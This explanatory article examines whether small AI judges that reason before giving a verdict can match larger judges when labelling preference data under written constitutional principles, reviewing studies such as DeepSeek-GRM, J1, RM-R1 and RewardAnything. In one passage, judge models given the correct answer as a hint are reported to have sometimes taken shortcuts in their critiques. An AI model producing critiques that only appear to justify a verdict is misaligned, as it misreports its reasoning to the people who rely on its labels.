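# Can reasoning before the verdict make up for a small AI judge?

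## How an AI judge turns a written principle into a training label

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, and further training then shapes their behavior. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better of two answers, and the model learns to produce answers like the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI is a variant in which a language model does some of the marking, guided by written principles. The model that compares the answers is called the judge, and the model in training is called the policy.

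*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A page of principles is easier to read and dispute than the tens of thousands of human labels RLHF typically uses, which nobody can read through and summarize. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness and used the judge's labels for harmlessness. They call the judge the feedback model.

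A judge may have to compare hundreds of thousands of pairs of answers, so a small, cheap one is attractive. But Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, found that smaller judges agreed less with human preferences. People still use small judges. For example, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, had models of 12 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) score and rank answers under a version of Claude's current constitution. One proposed remedy, which dates back to Constitutional AI, is to let the judge write out its reasoning before it decides. Researchers still dispute whether this makes up for a judge's small size.

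### From a prompt to a trained policy

An early version of the policy writes two answers to a prompt, often one that someone wrote to provoke a harmful reply. Software then draws a principle at random (Bai and colleagues had 16) and combines it with the conversation and the two answers in a multiple-choice question. The judge picks A or B, and its choice becomes the label. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

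The labels go to a third model, the preference model, which reads a single answer and returns a score. Its training pushes the scores of each pair apart in the direction of the label. Write p for the probability that the judge gave to answer A, r(A) and r(B) for the two scores, and σ for the function 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. The quantity to minimize is then

loss = −p · log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) · log σ(r(B) − r(A))

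For a single pair, this loss is lowest when r(A) − r(B) equals log(p/(1 − p)). A label of 0.7 for A calls for a score gap of about 0.85, and a label of 0.99 calls for a gap of about 4.6, so the judge's confidence directly affects the size of the reward gap. Because the preference model has to fit all the pairs at once, the judge's random errors tend to average out, but errors from consistently misreading a principle do not.

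In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge is no longer used at this stage, and the policy doesn't need to be given the principle, so the labels have to convey the principle's intended meaning.

Some newer setups skip a stage. Lee and colleagues also tried having the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, with no preference model in between. Gaebler and colleagues turned the constitution into a rubric, a checklist of 329 separately scored items, of which they used 89. They fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to the judge's own rankings, then trained the policy on the candidate answer that the sum ranked first. In both cases, a model still has to interpret how the wording applies to each answer.

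### One principle from the public

Anthropic's researchers wrote the first constitutions themselves. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to propose rules for a chatbot instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, an online deliberation platform, to submit 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. After moderation, 275 statements remained, and the participants fell into two opinion groups based on their votes.

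The team estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with a statement, then multiplied the two estimates to score it. A statement that either group rejected therefore scored low, however much the other group liked it. The team added statements from the highest score down until the list held 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged near-duplicates and reworded the results as instructions for comparing answers. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the resulting 75 principles.

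Principle 23 favors whichever answer "most provides balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". Huang and colleagues merged three public statements to write it: one about presenting all sides of a situation, one about "a question or political disagreement" and one about both sides of the political spectrum. Although two of the statements mention politics, the merged principle doesn't, so it applies just as much to a question about history or medicine.

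Huang and colleagues asked their finished models whether the moon landing was faked. The two answers below are invented examples of what the policy might write in response to that prompt. Answer A says no, sets out the evidence that the Apollo missions reached the moon, and explains where each of the main hoax claims goes wrong. Answer B says that opinions differ, gives one paragraph to NASA's account and one of equal length to the doubters, and invites readers to decide for themselves.

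Most people would probably say that A fits the principle better, because it covers the doubters' case and is objective about how well that case holds up. But B gives two sides equal space in a neutral tone, so a judge that matches the wording of the rule to the look of the answer will choose B. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) suggests that judges in general may be better suited to spotting clear surface signals than to weighing nuanced or context-dependent ones.

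If the prompt instead asked whether the minimum wage should go up, and the two answers kept the same structure, B's even-handed layout would be the better fit. The judge therefore has to work out what kind of question it has been given, then what "all sides" means for it, and only then compare the answers, which gives a small judge more chances to make a mistake.

Some answers are hard to classify as balanced or evasive. When asked whether climate change is real, the model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public constitution first declined to judge, then reported that the scientific consensus is overwhelmingly that it is. Huang and colleagues think the public constitution's stress on objectivity probably made their model more willing both to state the scientific consensus and to stay out of political questions. Because the constitution has 75 principles, nobody can trace either tendency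 to number 23 alone.

The judge in that experiment had another handicap. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, acknowledges that the team reused an old set of prompts and that some public principles may not have been relevant to them. The judge could therefore draw principle 23 when comparing two answers on a topic with no opposing sides.

### Three ways to label the same pair

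The quickest way to get a label is to ask for a direct verdict. The prompt shows the conversation, the principle and the two options, and ends with "The answer is:". The judge doesn't have to write anything, because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software can read off the probabilities for A and B. Suppose the log probabilities for the moon-landing pair are −1.6 for A and −0.9 for B. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 20 and 41 percent, with the rest spread over tokens that aren't answers. Dividing each probability by the sum of the two gives 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B.

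Those normalized figures are a soft label. A hard label would record only that the judge chose B. The judge leaned the wrong way here, but the soft label also records how unsure it was, so the target gap under the formula above is just 0.7 in B's favor. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones when the judge gave direct verdicts.

The order of the options can sway a direct verdict, and Lee and colleagues found this position bias especially common in smaller judges. To reduce it, they asked the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.33 in the original order and 0.51 in the swapped order, the label for A would be 0.42, which still wrongly favors B but less strongly than the first verdict did.

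Another way is to prompt the judge to reason before giving its verdict. Bai and colleagues added the words "Let's think step-by-step" and a few hand-written examples of good reasoning. They also replaced the judge, which had only learned to predict text, with a model trained by RLHF to be helpful, because the RLHF model typically wrote better reasoning. Lee and colleagues split the job into two calls. The judge first writes its rationale, then reads the original question again with the rationale attached, and software takes the probabilities from the second call.

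When the judge reasons about the moon-landing pair before giving a verdict, it writes out the intermediate steps that a direct verdict had to skip or compress, and it can build on them. It might write that the question has a factual answer, that B gives half its space to a claim the evidence rules out, and that A is therefore more objective. It might equally write that the principle asks for all sides, that B presents both, and that B is therefore more objective.

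Either way, the written argument usually states which answer won, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1. If the bad argument ends at 0.98 for B, the label corresponds to a gap of 3.9 in B's favor, more than five times the gap from the hesitant direct verdict. To avoid such extreme labels, Bai and colleagues clamped the probabilities to a narrow band around one half. Another option is to have the judge reason several times and average the results. If four out of five attempts favor A, the label is about 0.8, but the judge has to write five times as much.

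The newest way is to train the judge to reason. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) mentions work that trains judges on verdicts from stronger models and work that trains reward models to reason before they score. In distillation, a large judge writes out its reasoning and verdicts on many pairs, and the small judge is trained to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the small judge writes its own reasoning and is rewarded when its verdict matches a known label, so reasoning that leads to matching verdicts gradually becomes more likely. A judge with this training might have learned to check first whether a question has a settled answer, which is the check needed for the moon-landing pair.

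A small judge can only learn habits that its training labels reward. If the people or models that produced the labels took "all sides" in a principle to mean equal space for each side, the judge will learn to argue for equal space, and will probably argue for it well.

### What counts as a better judge

To say how far reasoning makes up for size, researchers need the accuracy of three judges on the same pairs: the small judge giving direct verdicts, the same small judge with reasoning, and a large judge giving direct verdicts. The share of the gap closed is then

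gap closed = (small with reasoning − small direct) / (large direct − small direct)

Suppose the small judge is right 64 percent of the time with direct verdicts and 70 percent with reasoning, and the large judge is right 80 percent of the time. Reasoning has then closed 6 points of a 16-point gap, or 37.5 percent. This figure is negative when reasoning makes the small judge less accurate and exceeds 100 percent when the small judge overtakes the large one. It is also unstable when the two judges start close together. If the large judge were right 66 percent of the time, the same 6-point gain would close 300 percent of the gap, mainly because the gap is only 2 points. If the large judge also reasons, it may well pull ahead again.

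In practice, a judge's accuracy means how often it agrees with reference labels, so the measure depends on how reliable those labels are. Lee and colleagues turn each soft label into a single choice and count how often it matches a human's preference. For their summarization task, they kept only the pairs on which the human had been highly confident. They cite an estimate that people labeling the original data agreed with each other just 73 to 77 percent of the time.

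The reference is even less reliable when the principle is nuanced, meaning that no fact or calculation can settle whether an answer follows it. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) single out two of the public principles, which ask for the "most worthwhile" and the "most acceptable" answer, as too vague to guide anyone. They also gave 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution to five models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and asked whether real chatbot answers complied. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach a unanimous verdict in more than half of the cases. This is a strict test, since one model can prevent a unanimous verdict, but for two of the rules the failure rate was above 85 percent.

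Larger judges that reason first have the same problem. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three of the leading models of the time OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior. Each model reasoned about possible violations before ruling on an answer. Any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when all judges always agree, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same text. Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to set values against each other, so the models would presumably agree more often on everyday cases. Still, a small judge that disagrees with one of these models on three cases in ten is doing no worse than the other two.

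One way to get a firmer reference is to ask the public about cases as well as rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, with some disagreements. In related work, OpenAI had participants rank answers to a prompt and then rate six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write their own criteria. Ratings like these would at least show whether the people who want "all sides" presented want them presented for the moon landing. They could also show that the public is evenly split, in which case the pair would have no single correct label.

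There are three views on what reasoning can do for a small judge. The most hopeful is that reasoning can replace size, because a judge that writes out the steps can reach verdicts it would miss if it answered immediately. A more skeptical view is that underlying ability sets the limit, and a judge that can't interpret a principle correctly will make the same mistake even with reasoning. The third is that the probabilities a judge assigns without reasoning make better labels, because they preserve uncertainty that a written argument tends to remove.

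## The case that reasoning can replace model size

Reasoning lets a judge do more computation before its verdict. The model runs once for each token it writes, and each run can use everything written so far. After 500 tokens, even a small judge has done a good deal of work that it couldn't have done if it had given its verdict immediately.

On the hopeful view, a small judge falls short mostly because it skips that extra work. In the moon-landing pair, a model with 8 billion parameters (8B) has almost certainly learned that the landings happened, and it can tell that Answer B gives the doubters half the space. If it still prefers B, it probably never put the two facts together. In writing, it could restate the principle, list what the principle requires, check each answer and revise its first impression, and none of these steps needs a very capable model.

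Judging may also take less ability than writing. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, and many people who couldn't write a good novel can tell which of two is better. The policy has to produce every word of its answer, while the judge only has to find the difference that matters between two finished answers, and would be right half the time by guessing. If judging does take less ability, a small judge could supervise a policy more capable than itself.

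How much easier judging is than answering depends on what the judge has to check. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-GRM, a 27B judge, on pairs where one answer was objectively correct and the other wrong. It chose correctly 59.8 percent of the time unaided and 91.6 percent with a reference answer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the reference raised its accuracy from 55.6 to 99.8 percent. Without the reference, the judge more or less had to solve the problem itself, so judging was hardly easier than answering. A judge applying a nuanced principle has no reference answer, but it seldom needs facts as obscure as those in GPQA, so the argument that judging is easier than answering may well hold better there.

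### How DeepSeek-GRM reaches a score

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek and Tsinghua University introduced DeepSeek-GRM in April 2025. They built it from Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google. GRM stands for generative reward model, a judge that writes its evaluation as text, from which software extracts the scores. DeepSeek-GRM reads a prompt with one or more answers and writes a few principles suited to that prompt, often with a percentage weight for each. It then critiques every answer using those principles and finally gives each answer a score from 1 to 10.

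One test prompt asked for a broad review of behavioral neuroscience, explained through analogies. The judge gave 30 percent of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30 percent to coverage, and 20 percent each to clarity and engagement. It scored the first answer 8 and the second 9, which matched the reference preference. A scoring model of the same size that writes no reasoning preferred the first.

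The idea of writing principles before judging came from a trial with untrained models. Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1 percent of the time on Chat Hard, a set of tricky chat comparisons. It scored 64.0 percent with principles it wrote itself and 68.0 percent with a filtered set from GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model of 2024. The filter kept only principles that had led to the correct verdict, so the last figure is closer to a ceiling than to a realistic score. Even so, the model judged much better with suitable criteria, without any change to its parameters.

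Liu and colleagues call their training method self-principled critique tuning. In the first stage, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5 (236B), wrote principles, critiques and scores three times for each comparison in a set with known preferences. The team discarded every attempt that didn't give the preferred answer the top score. They also discarded comparisons the model got right all three times, because these were too easy to teach anything. For some attempts they put the correct choice in the prompt as a hint, but the model sometimes took shortcuts in the resulting critiques. They then trained Gemma to imitate the remaining 186,000 examples, mixed with about 1.07 million examples of general instruction following.

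The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 items. The judge writes four evaluations of each item. An evaluation earns 1 if it gives the preferred answer the highest score and −1 otherwise, and training makes evaluations that beat the average of the four more likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the principles are sensible, so good principles become more common only because they tend to produce the right scores.

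Only part of the small judge's improvement seems to come from the much larger model's critiques used in the first stage of training. When the team left those critiques out and used reinforcement learning alone, the average score across four benchmarks (standard test sets) still rose from 66.1 to 68.7. The full recipe reached 69.9.

### Adding up repeated judgments

When software samples from the judge with some randomness, the judge writes different principles each time. DeepSeek-GRM can therefore evaluate the same answers k times and add up the results. If S(i, j) is the score of answer i in sample j, the final score is

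S(i) = S(i, 1) + S(i, 2) + … + S(i, k)

Randomly shuffling the answers before each sample tends to cancel out a preference for the first position. Adding the scores also gives a finer scale, since a single score has only ten possible values while the sum of 32 scores can range from 32 to 320.

In one example, the judge compared two short programs, only one of which was correct. Its first evaluation reported a nonexistent bug in the correct program and gave both programs an 8. The next two evaluations gave the correct program 9 and 10, and the faulty one 5 and 7. The totals were 27 and 20, so the judge picked the correct program despite the error in its first evaluation.

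To keep poor evaluations out of the sum, Liu and colleagues trained a second model, the meta reward model, also from Gemma-2-27B. It reads the principles and critiques in an evaluation and scores how likely the evaluation is to be correct. Only the highest-scoring half of the samples counts toward the sum. For the two programs, it scored the mistaken evaluation at −15.8 and the others at 1.3 and 1.7.

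The team compared sizes on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| DeepSeek-GRM version | Samples per item | Accuracy on RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16B | 1 | 82.9 |
| 27B | 1 | 86.0 |
| 27B | 8 | 87.7 |
| 27B | 32 | 88.5 |
| 27B with meta reward model | 8 | 89.8 |
| 27B with meta reward model | 32 | 90.4 |
| 236B | 1 | 85.3 |
| 671B | 1 | 88.4 |

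With 32 samples, the 27B judge matches a model about 25 times its size, and with the meta reward model it is ahead after 8. But the two judges start only 2.4 points apart, so small gains close a large percentage of the gap. Thirty-two samples close 104 percent of it, and adding the meta reward model closes 183 percent, which amounts to a lead of only 2 points.

The comparison also favors the small judge. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to fully train the models above 27B, so those models got no reinforcement learning and only 50,000 examples to imitate. This may be why the 236B model scores below the 27B one. The 27B judge scored 84.5 before reinforcement learning. The table thus compares a fully trained small judge given up to 32 attempts with a partly trained large judge given one. Training and repetition can evidently make up for a lot of missing size, but this requires writing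 32 evaluations per item.

Reasoning alone contributed less than the table suggests. The team also trained a scoring model that writes nothing, using the same base model and comparable data. It averaged 68.6 over four benchmarks, while DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 with one evaluation. Sampling 32 evaluations raised DeepSeek-GRM to 71.0, and filtering them with the meta reward model raised it to 72.8, above GPT-4o's 71.3. Repetition and filtering together therefore added more than the first round of reasoning. On PPE Preference, which records people's choices between chatbot answers, the scoring model scored 68.3 and the 32-sample version only 65.3.

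Reasoning for longer doesn't help much by itself either. DeepSeek-R1, a 671B model that writes very long chains of thought, scored 84.9 on a sample of 300 RewardBench items, below the 27B judge with a single evaluation. R1 did best of all on the reasoning questions but poorly on safety and Chat Hard. Its size and long reasoning didn't make up for its lack of training as a judge.

### J1 and pairs with a known winner

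Reinforcement learning requires a known correct verdict, but most chat prompts have no answer key. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta got around this by constructing pairs of answers in which one is worse by design. They took 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a language model alter each request slightly and answer the altered version. For example, if a user asks for a vegetarian dinner for six, the altered request might drop the word "vegetarian". The resulting answer may be well written, but it is wrong for the original request. The team added 5,000 mathematics problems, for which the worse answer reaches a wrong result.

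The judge gets a reward of 1 for picking the better answer and 0 otherwise. In a variant of the training, it judges each pair in both orders and gets 1 only if it is right both times. A judge that always chose the first answer would get half the available reward under the simple rule and none under the stricter one.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained two judges this way, from Llama models with 8B and 70B parameters. Both typically settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning. During training, the judges learned to list criteria, write a reference answer, compare the two candidates with it, and recheck their correctness. This is close to how a small judge should work under the hopeful view. Training did not directly reward any of these steps, although the starting prompt suggested the first two.

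The team also tested the untrained 8B and 70B Llama models. The last column gives the 8B judge's gain from training as a share of the gap between those two models, which is a rough estimate of how much of the gap training closed.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B | J1 8B | Llama 70B | J1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | Gap closed by J1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 41% |
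| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 | 76.5 | 41% |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 102% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 | 88.6 | 125% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 60% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 48.3 | 52.2 | 69.3 | 71.7 | 82% |

On these figures, an 8B judge recovers between two fifths and slightly more than all of the gap. These shares reflect the combined effect of reasoning and training, because the untrained models had seen none of the 22,000 pairs. The RewardBench results are probably slightly inflated, because the team used that benchmark to choose which version of each judge to keep. The shares are lowest on the two halves of PPE, one of which tests the judge against ordinary people's preferences.

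The same training also helps the larger model. On PPE Correctness, the 70B model's lead over the 8B model grew from 11.0 points before training to 13.7 after. On RewardBench, its lead shrank from 15.9 points to 7.6. So whether reasoning narrows the gap between small and large judges depends on the test, but the trained 70B judge is well ahead of the trained 8B judge in every row of the table.

Whitehouse and colleagues argue that J1 beats R1 when no calculation can settle which answer is better. On RewardBench, the 70B version of J1 leads R1 on Chat Hard (90.1 to 83.6) and safety (91.9 to 86.4), but trails it on reasoning. R1 is 1.7 points ahead on PPE Preference, which is just as subjective. The results show that a judge about a tenth of R1's size can come close to it, but they don't support a general lead on subjective questions.

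Repeated sampling helped J1 less than it helped DeepSeek-GRM. Taking a majority vote over 32 chains of reasoning removes only random mistakes, and it raised the 8B judge's overall accuracy on PPE from 59.8 to 61.3 percent, still short of the untrained 70B model's 65.8 percent.

The order of the answers also still affected the 8B judge's verdicts. The untrained 8B model changed its verdict on 44.1 percent of the PPE Correctness pairs when the answers were swapped. Ordinary J1 training lowered this to 36.8 percent, and the stricter reward lowered it to 28.7 percent. Another version of J1 scores one answer at a time, so order can't affect it. It gave both answers the same score on 9.4 percent of the pairs, but it was right more often than the other 8B versions when those had to be correct in both orders.

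### RM-R1, JudgeLRM and a stronger successor

Several other groups trained small reasoning judges in 2025. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge to classify each prompt as a reasoning problem or a chat prompt. The judge solves reasoning problems itself before judging the answers. For chat prompts, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and applies them. Training begins with about 8,700 chains of reasoning from larger models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and continues with reinforcement learning.

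The best 14B version averaged 79.6 on three benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o (77.7) and Nemotron-4-340B, a scoring model from Nvidia with 340 billion parameters (77.1). The best 7B version averaged only 73.9. Chen, Li and colleagues also trained two copies of the 32B model on the same full training set, one to give only the verdict and the other to reason first. The verdict-only copy averaged 77.4 and the reasoning copy 81.2. However, across 7B, 14B and 32B, the larger models gained more from the training, which weakens the case for using reasoning as a substitute for size.

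In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained even smaller judges, at 3B and 7B, by reinforcement learning alone and tested them on PandaLM, a benchmark of about 1,000 comparisons with human labels. The 7B judge agreed with people 78.3 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for R1 and 64.0 percent for the 7B model without this training. That is about the best evidence at this size that reasoning can make up for a small model, but the result doesn't seem to hold on other benchmarks. When Chen, Li and colleagues ran JudgeLRM on their three benchmarks, it averaged 64.3, well below the 72.8 of an ordinary 70B Llama model.

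In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a stronger small judge, the 8B Mix-GRM. They argue that the kind of reasoning matters more than its length. They trained Mix-GRM to cover many criteria when judging preferences, and to solve the problem first when there is a correct answer. They tested it on five benchmarks alongside its predecessors and two recent large models.

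| Model | Size | Average over five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 16B | 65.2 |
| JudgeLRM | 7B | 68.8 |
| RM-R1 | 7B | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward (writes no reasoning) | 8B | 76.5 |
| Mix-GRM | 8B | 79.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | much larger | 86.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not public | 87.2 |

Mix-GRM scores 9 to 14 points higher than the 2025 reasoning judges in the table, so small judges are improving quickly. It also beats Skywork-Reward, a model that outputs only a score, while none of the three older reasoning judges did. But large models have improved too. The 2025 judges became known for matching GPT-4o and R1, and the best of their successors in the table is still 7 points behind DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not specifically trained as a judge.

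### When someone else writes the principles

All the judges described so far generate their own criteria for a good answer. A judge that applies a public constitution can't do that. If the principle requires covering all sides of a situation, the judge may not replace it with a weighted list of clarity, accuracy and helpfulness, even if that list would predict people's preferences better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, identifies the source of the criteria as the main difference between judges that use rubrics. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, point out that users of DeepSeek-GRM or RM-R1 can't substitute their own principles.

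Liu and colleagues tried something close to this by giving the trained DeepSeek-GRM the filtered principles from GPT-4o that had raised the untrained Gemma model from 59.1 to 68.0 on Chat Hard. The trained judge's score fell from 78.3 to 77.0, and it also lost 1.3 points on a test of instruction following. These drops are small, but the filter had picked those principles because they led to correct verdicts, so they should have been about as helpful as supplied principles can be. GPT-4o, by contrast, improved when it used principles that DeepSeek-GRM had written. Evidently, a judge that is good at choosing its own criteria isn't necessarily good at applying another model's.

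*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8B judge to evaluate answers against written principles. The team wrote 200 principles about an answer's content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. For every training example, the judge reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers, reasons in writing, and then scores and ranks the answers by how well they follow the principle. The reward is higher the closer the judge's ranking comes to a reference ranking, and mixing up a very good answer with a poor one lowers the reward more than mixing up two similar ones.

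RewardAnything ordered 81.9 percent of the pairs correctly on the 50 principles it had never seen. GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 82.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 (671B) scored 80.7 percent. Qwen3-8B, the model RewardAnything was trained from, scored 71.3 percent. With its reasoning switched off, RewardAnything fell to 73.9 percent. If that is the small judge's score for direct verdicts and GPT-4.1 is the large judge, reasoning closes 93 percent of the gap. This estimate is a little high, because a judge trained always to reason is bound to do worse without reasoning, and one trained for direct verdicts might have scored above 73.9 percent.

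This is the best evidence that a small reasoning judge can apply other people's principles almost as well as a large one. Its main weakness is that the reference rankings came from large models. Four of them, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, ranked the answers, and an algorithm found the order most of them agreed on. Two people then checked each ranking, and RABench includes only those that both accepted. The training labels came from the same kind of consensus, but without the human check. RewardAnything was therefore trained to reproduce large models' judgments, and RABench mostly measures how well it does so. A small judge that can do this is still useful to anyone who would otherwise pay for a large one, but it also learns the large models' misreadings.

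The principles were also fairly easy to interpret. One is to prefer clear, concise language without jargon, and another is to prefer detailed answers with relevant examples. Yu and colleagues deliberately made each one specific and actionable, and none of the published examples is as vague as "most worthwhile". In a separate experiment, they found that principles worked best when their goals were clearly ranked and set out as structured rules. Public principles rarely have that ranking or structure.

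Tests with human labels are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues, at Nvidia, built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three people agreed that one answer satisfied a given principle, such as clarity, relevance or lack of repetition, and that the other didn't. RewardAnything scored 73.5 percent, and the 32B version of RM-R1 scored 73.9. Judges that compare two answers had to pick the better answer in both orders, which explains part of the drop. On JudgeBench, for example, RewardAnything was right 77.1 percent of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1 percent of the time when it came second.

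Wang and colleagues' own judges rate one answer at a time, so order can't explain their results. They trained a 70B model to judge whether an answer satisfies a principle with a single-token yes or no, and a 32B model to reason before doing the same. The smaller, reasoning judge scored higher on two benchmarks that mainly test correctness, by 86.2 to 83.6 on RM-Bench and 81.4 to 76.3 on JudgeBench. It scored lower on PrincipleBench, which tests whether answers follow a principle, by 83.8 to 91.6. Reasoning therefore more than made up for the smaller size only on the correctness benchmarks. The two judges also started from different model families, so the gaps may not be due to size and reasoning alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code focus too much on correctness.

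PrincipleBench also has a weakness, because a judge can do well on it without following the principle. A 70B scoring model that never sees the principle, and only rates how good an answer is overall, got 89.5 percent. The answer that satisfied the principle was evidently better in most other ways too. A public constitution matters most in the opposite case, when the principle favors an answer that the judge would otherwise have rejected.

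The nearest thing to such a case is a trial in which Yu and colleagues wrote one long safety principle with competing goals. Under it, a chatbot should refuse harmful requests, refuse as few harmless ones as possible, and be gentle and offer alternatives when it had to refuse. They trained a chatbot with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. Afterward, the chatbot refused slightly fewer harmless requests and turned more of its necessary refusals into constructive replies, so the judge must have applied the principle well enough to move the chatbot toward those goals. But the trial measured the chatbot's behavior, not the judge's verdicts, and it didn't include a larger judge for comparison.

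## The case that the judge's underlying ability sets the limit

Reasoning before the verdict can make up for a judge's small size if the judge already knows the relevant facts and only fails to combine them. That is a fair assumption for a question about the moon landing, but it is less safe for other topics. Suppose a parent asks what to give a ten-month-old with a cough, and the judge is told to prefer the less harmful answer. Answer A suggests a spoonful of honey in warm water. Answer B suggests fluids, and a call to the doctor if the cough lasts. B is better because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. A judge that never learned this could compare the answers carefully, note that honey is natural and soothing, and choose A, and further reasoning would mostly produce more arguments for honey.

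The judge in this example lacks a fact about consequences. Other judges may lack a norm, such as what a particular community considers respectful, or context, such as that a harmless-looking phrase is a slur in one country. A judge can draw only on its parameters and its prompt, so if it can't find or infer what it lacks from these, writing more reasoning won't help.

Misreading a principle does similar damage. A judge that takes "all sides" to mean equal space for each side will apply that reading at every later step, even though each step may be valid. It will probably misread the principle the same way on the next attempt, so a majority vote won't fix the error.

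A simple model makes the argument more exact. Let k be the share of pairs for which the judge knows enough, a its accuracy on those pairs, and g its accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = k · a + (1 − k) · g

On the skeptical view, reasoning can push a judge's accuracy on the pairs it knows enough to decide (a) toward 1, but it barely changes the share of such pairs (k) or the accuracy on the rest (g). Suppose a small judge knows enough to decide 70 percent of pairs and a large one 90 percent. If both get 80 percent of those pairs right with direct verdicts and guess on the rest, the small judge scores 71 percent and the large one 77. With flawless reasoning, they would score 85 and 95. The small judge would then beat the large judge's direct verdicts, closing 233 percent of the original gap, but it would trail a large judge that also reasons by 10 points, up from 6. If a misreading makes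 the small judge wrong on 70 percent of the pairs it doesn't know enough to decide, even flawless reasoning gets it only to 79 percent.

So a hard limit can exist even when reasoning closes much of the gap. The disagreement is about how large k is for a small judge applying a nuanced principle.

### How much knowledge reasoning can recover

A model that learned a fact in training can still fail to produce it when asked directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps models answer even factual questions that require no intermediate steps. Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation, regardless of what the model writes. The rest comes from writing down related facts, which makes the right one easier to retrieve. A judge that misses infant botulism in a direct verdict might therefore recall it after writing a few sentences about babies and honey.

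*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has stored in its parameters from facts it never stored. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 15 percent of the facts they hadn't stored. This result is the best direct support for the skeptical argument, although it also shows that k isn't completely fixed.

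Both papers are about facts, and neither tests whether a model can recover a norm or the intended meaning of a rule in the same way. An 8B model was presumably trained on thousands of discussions of fairness and false balance, so a poor reading of "all sides" may be a failure of recall, which reasoning could fix. But small models store less than large ones. *Thinking to Recall* also found that accuracy improved when chains of reasoning without invented facts were favored, and a small judge is likely to write fewer such chains.

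### The first test, in Constitutional AI

In the earliest experiment on reasoning judges, the larger ones did better. Anthropic's researchers had already written 221 conversations, each ending in two possible replies, and ranked the replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models soon picked the better reply well over 90 percent of the time, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder comparisons. Most were subtle tests of harmlessness, and in some the correct choice was a harmless and helpful reply over an evasive one.

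On the combined 438 comparisons, accuracy rose with model size, up to the largest model at 52B. Reasoning improved accuracy significantly for the larger models. Averaging the probabilities from five chains of reasoning added a little more, but that gain could be chance, since a judge that scores 80 percent on 438 pairs has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. In 2022, a model had to be fairly large before reasoning helped it much as a judge, so reasoning did little to make up for a small judge's size.

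The same research contains some evidence against this view. In an earlier stage of Constitutional AI, a model writes a harmful answer, critiques it under a principle, and then revises it. Bai and colleagues tried leaving out the critique and had a 52B preference model score the revisions for harmlessness. Small models' revisions generally scored higher when the models wrote a critique first, but the critique made no noticeable difference for large models.

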